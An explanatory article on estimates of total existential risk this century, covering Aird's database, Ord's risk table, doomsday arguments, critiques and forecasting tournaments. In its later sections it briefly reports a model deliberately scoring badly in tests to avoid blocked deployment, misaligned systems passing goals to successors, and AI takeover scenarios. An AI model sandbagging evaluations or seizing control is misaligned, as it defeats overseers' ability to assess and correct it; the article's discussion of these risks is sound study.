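# How high is total existential risk this century?

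## The question, and Michael Aird's database of answers

Total existential risk is the probability that at least one existential catastrophe, from any cause, happens within a given period. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as the philosopher Toby Ord defines it in *The Precipice* (2020). Published estimates for this century or the next hundred years range from about 1% to 50%. The spread matters because people have used these estimates to choose careers and decide which dangers to work on first.

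### What the terms cover

The reference entry *Existential catastrophe* lists the three outcomes that Ord's definition covers: human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia. Extinction is only one of these, so nobody's estimate of extinction risk should exceed their estimate of existential risk over the same period. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but need not end its long-term potential, and it can be far more likely than extinction. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports best guesses about disasters before 2100 from participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. The median answer was 5% for a natural pandemic that kills at least a billion people and 0.05% for one that kills everybody. For superintelligent AI, the median was 5% for both death tolls.

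The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the notion of existential risk in 2002, classifies these risks differently. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) lists four classes: extinction; permanent stagnation, where humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity; flawed realisation, where it reaches maturity in a way that is irremediably bad; and subsequent ruination, where it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them. By "humanity" Bostrom means all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so the gradual replacement of *Homo sapiens* by a worthwhile descendant would not count as extinction.

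In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves finds that it is not completely clear which events count as existential catastrophes, and that terminology varies. This is partly because "potential" and "dystopia" are evaluative words. Two people could agree on every fact about a stable world government in 2100 and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe. They would then give different totals for existential risk even with the same forecasts.

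Total existential risk is the probability of at least one existential catastrophe this century. It is smaller than the sum of the individual risks, because two catastrophes in the same century would still count once. For example, two independent risks of 10% each give a total of 19%.

### Aird's list of crucial questions

In July 2020 Michael Aird published a long list of "crucial questions for longtermists" for Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk. Its starting assumption was longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Aird observed that money and talent had flowed into the field for a decade, while the thinking about how to use them was scattered across articles, blogs, books and podcasts, often with different words for the same thing. He wanted the list to serve as a research agenda and a structured reading list, and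 to help people see where they disagreed.

Aird included a question if its answer might be a crucial consideration, meaning one "likely to cause a major shift of our view of interventions or areas". In practice, he looked for points where longtermists held different beliefs and acted on them, or would act differently if they learned more. He added some that he thought people had overlooked. He left out questions on which practically all longtermists agreed, as well as most purely moral questions.

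The question of total risk comes near the top of the list, under the value of reducing existential risk. The entry reads, in full: "How high is total existential risk? How will the risk change over time?" The neighbouring questions are about how good the future might be without an existential catastrophe and how bad it would be with one. Aird broke those into sub-questions but didn't do the same for total risk, and he gave no time limit or answer. The components of total risk (AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, nuclear weapons, climate change, totalitarianism) have their own headings further down. In a draft of the list, Aird added a footnote to the question pointing to his database of estimates.

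An estimate of total risk means little without a time limit, because even a tiny annual risk, if it never falls, makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years. Most people who have answered chose a period of about a century.

### The database

The database is three months older than the list. Aird announced it on 15 April 2020 in *Database of existential risk estimates* (posting as MichaelA, 2020). It was a public spreadsheet of every estimate he knew of for existential risk or similarly extreme outcomes. He took many entries from an appendix to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) and added figures from less formal sources such as interviews and forum comments.

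Aird was concerned that a few numbers had too much influence. He was willing to bet that most of his readers had seen the 2008 Oxford survey's estimate of extinction risk by 2100, and he believed it had played a part in his own change of career. Yet the survey was informal and by then twelve years old. Its report does not state how many people answered; the appendix by Beard and his co-authors gives the number as 13. Aird expected Ord's new figures to play the same role for perhaps another dozen years. He argued that when so few estimates are available, people anchor on the ones they have seen and then adopt them because others have. His remedy was to present many different estimates, hoping that their anchoring effects would partly cancel out. He also put a blank template first in the post so that readers could write down their own estimates before looking at anyone else's.

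The spreadsheet groups estimates by subject, with total risk first and then AI, biological risks, nanotechnology, nuclear war, climate change and natural risks. Conditional estimates have a separate sheet, as do estimates of less extreme disasters. Aird converted every figure to a percentage and recorded whether he had properly read the source himself.

Aird did not trust the entries much. Nobody has data on earlier human extinctions, and long-range forecasts have little track record. Many of the figures are quick guesses. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said he had made up his 10% for the value lost through failures to align AI, and that he would give different numbers if asked again. People who produce such estimates also tend to be already worried about existential risk, which selects for pessimism. Aird warns on the front sheet that the estimates are "unlikely to be very independent",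 since many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures and talked at length. Ten similar numbers may therefore carry little more information than two or three.

Sometimes Aird could not tell what a person was estimating. When a reader pointed him to the physicist Frank Tipler's remark that humans would be wiped out this century, Aird recorded the quotation and left the figure blank. Tipler might have meant that the probability was above 50%, or only that the danger deserved more attention, and he might have meant the end of civilisation rather than extinction.

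In a self-review in December 2021, Aird still ranked the database among his most useful posts. He found it "kind of crazy" that nothing much like it had existed before, given how simple it was to make and how new he was to the field. He also thought the post was too meandering and self-doubting, and he wanted somebody to rebuild the spreadsheet to resemble a better one he was making for nuclear risk. The front sheet of the original spreadsheet lists its last update as 1 May 2023.

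### Putting the estimates on one scale

The entries under total risk include estimates from the philosophers John Leslie, Bostrom, William MacAskill and Ord, the astronomer Martin Rees, Benjamin Todd, who wrote for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and the public forecasting platform Metaculus. Others come from Willard Wells and Fergus Simpson, who built on the doomsday argument, which infers how long humanity will last from our position in its history. The first five columns of the table below follow a copy of the spreadsheet dated 20 May 2020 (Aird 2020). The last column is calculated from those figures using the formula after the table.

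| Who | Year | Outcome | Period | Figure | Per 100 years, at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | 1996 | Extinction | Next 500 years | 30% or more | 7% or more |
| Bostrom | 2002 | Existential disaster | None given | Probably 25% or more | Cannot convert |
| Rees | 2003 | End of present civilisation | To end of century | 50% or more | 51% or more |
| Oxford survey | 2008 | Extinction | Before 2100 | 19% (median) | 20% |
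| Wells | 2009 | Extinction | One year | 0.3–0.4% | 26–33% |
| Simpson | 2016 | Global catastrophe | One year | 0.2% | 18% |
| Todd or 80,000 Hours | 2017 | Extinction | Next century | Probably 3% or more | 3% or more |
| Metaculus | 2019 | No living humans on Earth | By 1 January 2100 | 1% (median), 8% (mean) | 1.2%, 10% |
| MacAskill | 2019–20 | Existential catastrophe | 21st century | 1% | 1.2% |
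| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | About 17% (1 in 6) | 17% |

Differences in period are the easiest to remove. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe over *N* years and *r* the risk in each year. If *r* is the same every year, humanity gets through all *N* years with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*, which must equal 1 − *p*. Hence

*r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*N*),

and the risk over a century is 1 − (1 − *r*)^100. Leslie's 30% over 500 years gives an annual risk of about 0.07% and a century risk of about 7%. The survey's 19% over the 92 years from 2008 to 2100 gives about 0.23% a year, or 20% a century. People do get this wrong. The October 2021 version of Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk* turned Leslie's figure into about 9% per century, which would compound to 38% over five centuries.

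All of this assumes that the risk is constant. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses the general form, in which a hazard *m*(*t*) can change over time and the probability of surviving to time *t* is exp(−∫₀ᵗ *m*(*s*) d*s*). The formula above is the special case where *m* is constant. A constant hazard is a fair description of asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Bostrom argues that most of the risk in the foreseeable future comes from human activity, and much of it from technologies that do not exist yet. The hazard would then rise as they arrive, and it might fall again if humanity learned to manage them. Leslie's 30% is therefore compatible with a century risk anywhere from zero, if all of it comes after the first hundred years, to 30%, if all of it falls within them. Extending the survey's estimate from 92 years to 100 introduces little error by comparison.

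The estimates cover different outcomes, and no formula can correct for that. The survey's 19% is for extinction alone, so a respondent who also feared permanent collapse or dystopia should have had a higher total for existential risk. Rees's figure overstates existential risk, since our present civilisation could end and another could rise in its place. Several entries are also bounds rather than central guesses. Leslie, for example, wrote that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction was "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent", so 30% is the lowest risk he had in mind.

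The entries are also based on different assumptions about how much people will do to reduce the risks. Ord's estimate of one in six already allows for people taking the risks more seriously, and his business-as-usual estimate is about one in three. Beard and his co-authors treat risk assessments in general as business-as-usual estimates. Anyone who read Ord's one in six that way would understate his business-as-usual estimate by half.

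The May 2020 copy has annual, century and quality-weighting columns, possibly added by somebody other than Aird, that give a mean of 18.2% per century from eight of the entries. This mean combines estimates of extinction, the end of present civilisation and global catastrophe, so it doesn't represent a consensus on any one of them. *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, an unsigned set of slides, lists this kind of pooling as a common fault, along with giving weak sources the same weight as strong ones.

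### How the figures change in the retelling

People often define a risk carefully but then use the estimate as if it measured something else. Growiec and Prettner quote Ord's definition of existential risk correctly in a footnote, but later in the same paper they report his one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which also includes some collapses and dystopias, and it covers the hundred years to 2120. At constant risk, shortening the period to 80 years would by itself lower one in six to about 14%, and excluding the collapses and dystopias would lower it further.

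In 2013, Bostrom also used figures for extinction to support a claim about total existential risk. He called estimates of 10–20% this century "fairly typical", citing the 2008 survey and the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. The Stern Review assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year (9.5% a century) in order to set a discount rate. A contributor to the forum thread *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* used the same two sources to arrive at "~10% or 5-19%". The May 2020 copy of the database leaves out Stern's number because Stern did not mean it as an estimate. In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) warn that a figure produced for one purpose is easy to misapply to another, and that policymakers and journalists tend to turn ranges and bounds into single predictions.

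Even specialists sometimes misreport these estimates. Beard and his co-authors cite Simpson for a 20% probability that humanity will not survive the next century. Simpson's sentence, as Aird noticed, refers to a "global catastrophic risk" of 0.2% per year, which compounds to 18% over a century if it stays constant. Aird came to think that his own database could make this problem worse, because it draws attention to the numbers and away from their wording. In May 2021 he wrote that he should have warned of "hedge drift", the gradual loss of caveats as people repeat a claim.

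### How people arrive at the numbers

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated ten methods on four criteria: rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. Every method scored low or very low on at least one criterion, and the more accessible methods tended to score worse on the other three. Adapting large scientific models, such as climate models, rated very low on accessibility but high on everything else. The doomsday argument and its relatives are accessible to anyone but rated very low on the other criteria.

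Simple models built on historical data did not do much better. Two teams used the same model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. Individual opinions scored very low on handling uncertainty, since few estimators had trained themselves in calibration or stated how unsure they were.

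The total-risk entries in Aird's table come mostly from the weaker end of this scale: doomsday reasoning, individual judgement, one small survey and a forecasting platform that could never reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction. None comes from a detailed model of how the separate hazards combine, and it is hard to see how anyone could build one at present.

Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to make more use of structured elicitation, particularly the Delphi technique. In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers questions, and a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons. Anyone with an extreme answer has to defend it, and everyone may then revise their answers over one or more further rounds. The method is slow and needs trained organisers, and a badly chosen panel can still agree on a bad answer. But unlike a show of hands at a conference,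 it requires experts to give their reasons.

Beard and his co-authors were most critical of their own field, where researchers kept repeating badly made estimates when better ones existed, and left out their reasoning and uncertainty even when including them would have taken almost no effort. Seth Baum, a risk researcher, replied in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility. They accepted his point, but argued that the field was so far from having to choose between them that it could easily improve on both.

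## The case that the risk is about one in six or higher

The high estimates differ greatly in how fully they are explained. Leslie gave a philosophical argument, Rees made an overall judgement, and the Oxford respondents gave numbers without reasons. Ord estimated each danger separately, so readers can check where his total comes from.

### Leslie and the doomsday argument

John Leslie's estimate of 30% or more over five centuries drew partly on the doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised. Leslie became its best-known defender. The argument starts from a point about sampling. If an urn is equally likely to hold 10 numbered balls or 1,000, and somebody draws number 7, the odds are now 100 to 1 that the urn holds 10. The chance of drawing that number is 1 in 10 with 10 balls and 1 in 1,000 with 1,000.

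Leslie treats each person's place in the order of human births like the number on a ball drawn at random. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far. In one possible future, humanity dies out after 200 billion births, and in another it reaches 20 trillion. If the ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and so on gives the short future a probability of 5%, the odds start at 5:95. A birth rank near 100 billion is 100 times as likely in the short future, so the odds rise to 500:95, which is a probability of 84%.

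The argument only multiplies a person's existing estimate of the risk, so Leslie still had to start from actual dangers. Many philosophers also reject the multiplication. One reply is that a future with 100 times as many people has 100 times as many chances to include any given person, which exactly cancels the adjustment. Leslie accepted that the argument weakens if the number of future people is not yet determined.

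The result also depends on whether one counts years or births. Aird lists a related argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who in 1993 gave a 95% probability that humanity would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott assumed that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in humanity's lifespan. If humanity is 200,000 years old, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is then *t*/(200,000 + *t*), which is 0.05% for a century. If one counts births instead, the next century will add about 13 billion at current rates to the 100 billion so far, and the same formula gives 13/113, or about 12%. These answers differ by a factor of more than 200, so this style of reasoning gives little support to any particular figure for this century.

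### Rees and the Oxford survey

Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty" that our present civilisation would survive the century. Yetman (2026) summarises his reasons in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*. Governments can dismantle nuclear weapons but cannot uninvent them. Rees feared biotechnology even more, because biological weapons are hard to track and a laboratory could release a modified germ by accident. He also listed nanotechnology, AI and particle collisions that might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could engulf the Earth. He wanted experiments that risky to go ahead only with public approval.

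Several of the biological disasters in Yetman's account would kill millions of people but fall far short of ending civilisation. Rees's 50% is a judgement about the whole list, and nobody could derive it from the individual items.

The 2008 Oxford survey gives medians for individual risks as well as its overall median of 19% for extinction by 2100. The individual medians are 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 5% for superintelligent AI, 4% for all wars, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.5% for a nanotechnology accident. Nuclear war, at 1%, is presumably part of the figure for wars. If the listed risks are independent, they combine to about 16%, which leaves some room for dangers that respondents added, such as a totalitarian world government. The two nanotechnology risks together counted for slightly more than AI. Twelve years later Ord put nanotechnology in a group of five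 dangers to which he gave 2% in total, so specialists' rankings can change a good deal in a decade.

Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians could be too high. They also mentioned unpacking bias, people's tendency to give an outcome a higher probability when it is split into named parts. Ord's method is open to the same bias.

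### Ord's table of risks

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe by 2120.

| Danger | Chance by 2120 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
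| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |

The table's best-supported estimates are those for natural risks. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction is *r* per century, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − *r*)^2000. If *r* is 1%, that chance is about 2 in a billion, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 0.1% the chance is 13.5%, and at 0.01%, roughly Ord's figure for all natural risks combined, it is 82%.

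A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which also implies an extinction risk of around 0.01% per century. This estimate isn't open to the objection that humanity's own survival record was bound to look good because only survivors can look back at it.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) describes two limits of the argument, both taken from Ord's own discussion. It applies most neatly to extinction and less well to unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. It also fits pandemics badly, because air travel has changed how diseases spread and medicine has changed how people fight them. For this reason, Ord puts even "naturally" arising pandemics in his chapter on future risks.

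### Why human-made risks dominate

No comparable record exists for human-made dangers. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, and if they carried a 10% risk per century, humanity would still have had a 92% chance of surviving until now. Our survival so far is therefore very weak evidence about the size of the risk, and the estimates have to come from arguments about how each catastrophe would happen.

Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000 because he knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with present arsenals to human extinction, and no solid account of how one could permanently end civilisation. He rates the risk from engineered pandemics over 30 times higher because biotechnology keeps getting easier to use. In an interview quoted in the critical blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, he says the number of people able to attempt one could grow "thousands or millions of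 times larger". Very few people want to kill everyone, but a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Ord also worries about well-meaning scientists who make pathogens deadlier or more transmissible to study them, since pathogens escape from laboratories more often than most people realise.

For AI, Ord focuses on a scenario in which a system with its own goals seizes control of the future. In *The Precipice*, he calls this "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book", a line the interviewer quoted to him in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025).

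Aird could not tell what Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for "unaligned AI" includes. It might cover only systems that pursue goals their operators did not want. It might also cover systems that try to obey but make catastrophic mistakes, systems that obey a malicious operator, or systems that give people what they think they value rather than what they actually value. Ord mentions deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power to AI as further threats, but does not say whether the estimate includes them. If it does not, his total leaves out threats he recognizes and is too low. Aird suspected that several of these problems contribute substantially to the risk.

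The rows for "other" and "unforeseen" human-made risks surprised Aird more. "Other" covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from space, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Ord puts the risk from the "other" group at 20 times that of nuclear war, and the risk from the unforeseen group at 33 times. Some allowance for the unknown is reasonable, since a similar list from 1930 would probably have left out nuclear weapons. But the two rows together come to about 5%, more than engineered pandemics, and it is hard to see what evidence could change the unforeseen figure. Aird had no firm view on whether either figure was too high, but he thought 1 in 1,000 was probably too high for "other environmental damage", which includes overpopulation, resource depletion and biodiversity loss.

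### Working out the total

If the dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is the product of the chances of avoiding each:

0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² ≈ 0.82.

The two smallest risks make no visible difference to the total, which is about 18%, close to Ord's rounded one in six. Whether the risks are independent matters less than one might expect. If they never overlapped, the total would be their sum, 19%, and if they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 10%, the size of the largest.

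The total depends mostly on the AI row, which accounts for more than half of the sum. Without AI, the total is about 9%. Aird's database has AI estimates above and below Ord's: the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave 50% in 2020, and James Fodor, in a reply to Ord, gave 0.05% for one pathway. Using Shlegeris's figure raises the total to 54%, while using Fodor's leaves it near 9%, mostly from pandemics and the two miscellaneous rows.

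Ord says that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Dividing every estimate by three would give a total of about 6%, and multiplying them all by three would give about 47%. Aird found even this range surprisingly narrow. He thought that a person might still be unsure of the order of magnitude after a decade of study. He also pointed out that the uncertainty is lopsided, because the risk from AI could be 100 times smaller than Ord's figure but not 100 times larger, which would put it above 100%.

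A 10% estimate of the risk from AI can be reasonable even if the risk might be tiny. Somebody who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.02% should still say about 10%, because the average depends almost entirely on the higher possibility. To show that 10% is too high, a sceptic has to show that the higher possibility deserves less weight.

Ord's total also assumes that people will respond to the risks. He compares humanity's situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and he expects people to remove one before pulling the trigger. If the response is weaker than he expects, the total is higher, even if he is right about every technology.

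### The 2024 update

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord reassessed his four best-known risks. He judged that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and pandemic and AI risk had moved in no clear direction. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded his original estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much.

Ord came to see climate risk as lower for two reasons. The world was no longer heading for the worst of the standard emissions scenarios, and climate scientists had narrowed their estimate of the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. In his view, people reduced the danger by cutting emissions, while the better estimate of warming only showed that the danger had been smaller than he feared.

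Russia had invaded Ukraine, and a new nuclear arms race looked likely. Ord's reason for his low estimate of nuclear risk assumed the arsenals of 2020, so larger ones would weaken it. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also withdrawn from the field.

Neither change affects the total much. Doubling the nuclear figure would add less than 0.1 percentage points. Pandemics and AI matter more, and Ord's evidence on them pointed both ways. Governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic after COVID-19, and language models could help more people make dangerous pathogens. But several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, and genetic sequencing and cleaner indoor air showed promise for protecting people even against unknown diseases.

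One improvement Ord saw in AI risk by 2024 was that language models were "not (inherently) agents". They predicted text and did not pursue goals in the world, so the scenario in *The Precipice* did not directly apply to them. They had also learned from a huge amount of human writing about right and wrong. Ord thought they might level off near human ability, because that was the level of the writing they learned from. He saw the race between the largest technology companies as a reason for concern, but thought it was good news that governments had started to pay attention.

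### What has happened to its premises

Some of the good news about AI did not last. In November 2025 Ord explained that developers had combined language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for achieving results, making the models "more like agents again". The same training had pushed them past human level on some tasks in mathematics and coding. He described tests in which a model deliberately did badly because it had learned that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it. He found the case for AI risk less speculative than in 2020, though he still thought progress might stall or alignment might be fairly easy.

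New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, was due to lapse in February 2026. Ord noted in 2024 that the two countries could not renew it again and would have to negotiate a replacement while on terrible terms.

Ord's newest figures, from an interview recorded in July 2026, are about when transformative AI will arrive. He defines this as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. His median date is 2038 (Wiblin 2026). According to the transcript, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he puts the chance of arrival in the next five years at about 20%, and his 80% range runs from roughly three years to a century. That range implies about a 90% chance that such systems arrive within a hundred years. If he still puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1 in 10, and if only systems of this kind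 could cause one, his figures imply that humanity has about an 8 in 9 chance of avoiding catastrophe if they arrive.

He gave reasons for thinking it could. Companies are using AI to improve AI gradually, with people still involved, and he finds this "somewhat safer" than the older picture of a program that rewrites itself overnight. Models also reason largely in readable English, so people can inspect much of their thinking. But he expects faster progress to outpace safety research, and he warns that a misaligned system could pass its goals on to the successors it helps to build.

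Other people now give higher figures over shorter periods. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. That is at least as high as Ord's figure for AI, even though it covers a tenth of the time and counts only extinction. Harford is unimpressed by such numbers and suggests that people make them up because the real question is too complicated to hold in their heads.

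Evidence about present systems is more reassuring. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. An assessment of current models cannot confirm a 10% risk over a century. But if the risk is low because capabilities are limited, this evidence will become less reassuring as the models improve.

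## The case that the risk is far lower, or cannot be estimated

Some critics of Ord's one-in-six estimate offer much smaller numbers. Others argue that nobody knows enough to give a number, and a few people hold both views.

### MacAskill and Fodor

William MacAskill put the risk this century at 1% in an interview in 2019–20. That is far below Ord's total, but still about 100 times the risk from natural causes. MacAskill (2022), in *The beginning of history*, still describes a significant risk of extinction from new technologies, including AI, engineered pathogens and nanotechnology weapons. That description is consistent with an estimate of either 1% or 10%.

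Fodor's *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (2020) gives much lower probabilities for Ord's two largest named risks. Fodor split each risk into steps and estimated the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones had happened.

| Danger | Step | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | A pathogen able to cause extinction is possible | 1% |
| | Making it becomes feasible this century | 10% |
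| | Somebody makes and releases it | 20% |
| | Public health measures fail in all major countries | 10% |
| | Medicine fails to respond in time | 10% |
| | **Product** | **0.0002%** |
| Unaligned AI | AI outperforms people at essentially everything this century | 50% |
| | It gains the power to dominate humanity | 10% |
| | It has a reason to do so | 10% |
| | It causes extinction or keeps control permanently | 10% |
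| | **Product** | **0.05%** |

Fodor argued that if about 7,000 survivors could rebuild the population, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity to cause extinction. Ebola, the deadliest transmissible disease he knew of, kills about 90% of those infected. He also argued that improving one of a pathogen's traits can weaken another. In 2012 the virologist Ron Fouchier bred a bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, but none of the six ferrets that caught it that way died. Fodor added that anyone who wanted to kill everybody would have to test the pathogen on many people in different climates without attracting attention.

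One reply was that natural pathogens are a poor guide to which pathogens are physically possible. But raising Fodor's first step from 1% to 50% would increase his product to only 0.01%, still more than 300 times below Ord's 1 in 30. Part of the remaining gap is due to definitions, because Fodor estimated extinction alone. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Exaggerating the risks*, also finds too little support for Ord's figure. He points out that many of the estimates by the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie are orders of magnitude lower than those of leading effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members give existential risk high priority.

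On AI, Fodor denied that intelligence alone brings power. Ord had cited Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as individuals who came to control a large share of the world. Fodor replied that none of them was the greatest mind of his generation, and that they took over existing organisations by inspiring loyalty and fear, which would be hard for a program without a body. He also doubted that an AI would single-mindedly maximise a reward, or that its goals would stay fixed for ever. His argument that deep learning was too narrow to lead to general intelligence now looks much less plausible.

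The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah answered with his own numbers for the same four steps: 80%, 5%, 30% and 99%, which multiply to about 1.2%. When he considered many AI systems seizing power together instead of one acting alone, he got about 8%, or 160 times Fodor's figure. The last step accounts for a factor of ten in that difference, because Fodor thought an AI takeover would probably not be permanent, while Shah saw little reason to expect a system that had subjugated humanity to change its mind.

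Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also produce estimates that are too low. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who survives one stage is probably stronger than he looked, so he is more likely to survive the next. Fodor's probabilities are conditional, which in principle avoids this error, provided that he raised each one to account for the earlier steps having happened.

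### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons, and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Participants made and explained their forecasts, debated them in teams and then revised them. Because a correct prediction of extinction could never be rewarded, the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for predicting what other participants would say.

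A catastrophe, for the tournament, meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. Neither definition covers a permanent dystopia, so the totals are not directly comparable with Ord's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion that followed it give these medians for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
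|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at only 0.01%, about a seventh of the chance they gave nuclear war. Ord, by contrast, puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 33 times the risk from nuclear war. The two groups of forecasters disagreed most about AI.

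Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. Some participants blamed the format, saying that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames, many people wrote their notes hastily, and feedback could take more than a week. But the disagreement may also be fundamental. The people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers on 45 shorter-term indicators, so they expected much the same near future and drew different conclusions from it.

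The expert median may be too high because of who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%), and those who stayed may have been unusually open to arguments about the end of the world. The organisers warned that their experts did not represent their fields. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk from every source, although that skill may be unrelated to predicting extinction.

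### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual did no better than someone assuming that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a reason to trust group medians over any one person's forecast.

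Both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, note that AI has since made new contributions to theoretical physics. Both groups also overestimated climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

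Short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so the results give no direct reason to prefer either the experts' 6% or the superforecasters' 1%. The superforecasters' errors do weaken one possible reason for their low figure, the belief that powerful AI is far off, but they do not affect the belief that people would keep control of it. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

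### Metaculus and the surveys of 2026

The Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) had a forecast of 1% in October 2025, with about 1,800 forecasters. The forecast was also 1% in January 2025, when Metaculus showed a range of 0.1% to 8% around it. Forecasters think smaller disasters are much more likely, and give a 33% chance that the human population will fall by at least 10% over some five-year period before 2100.

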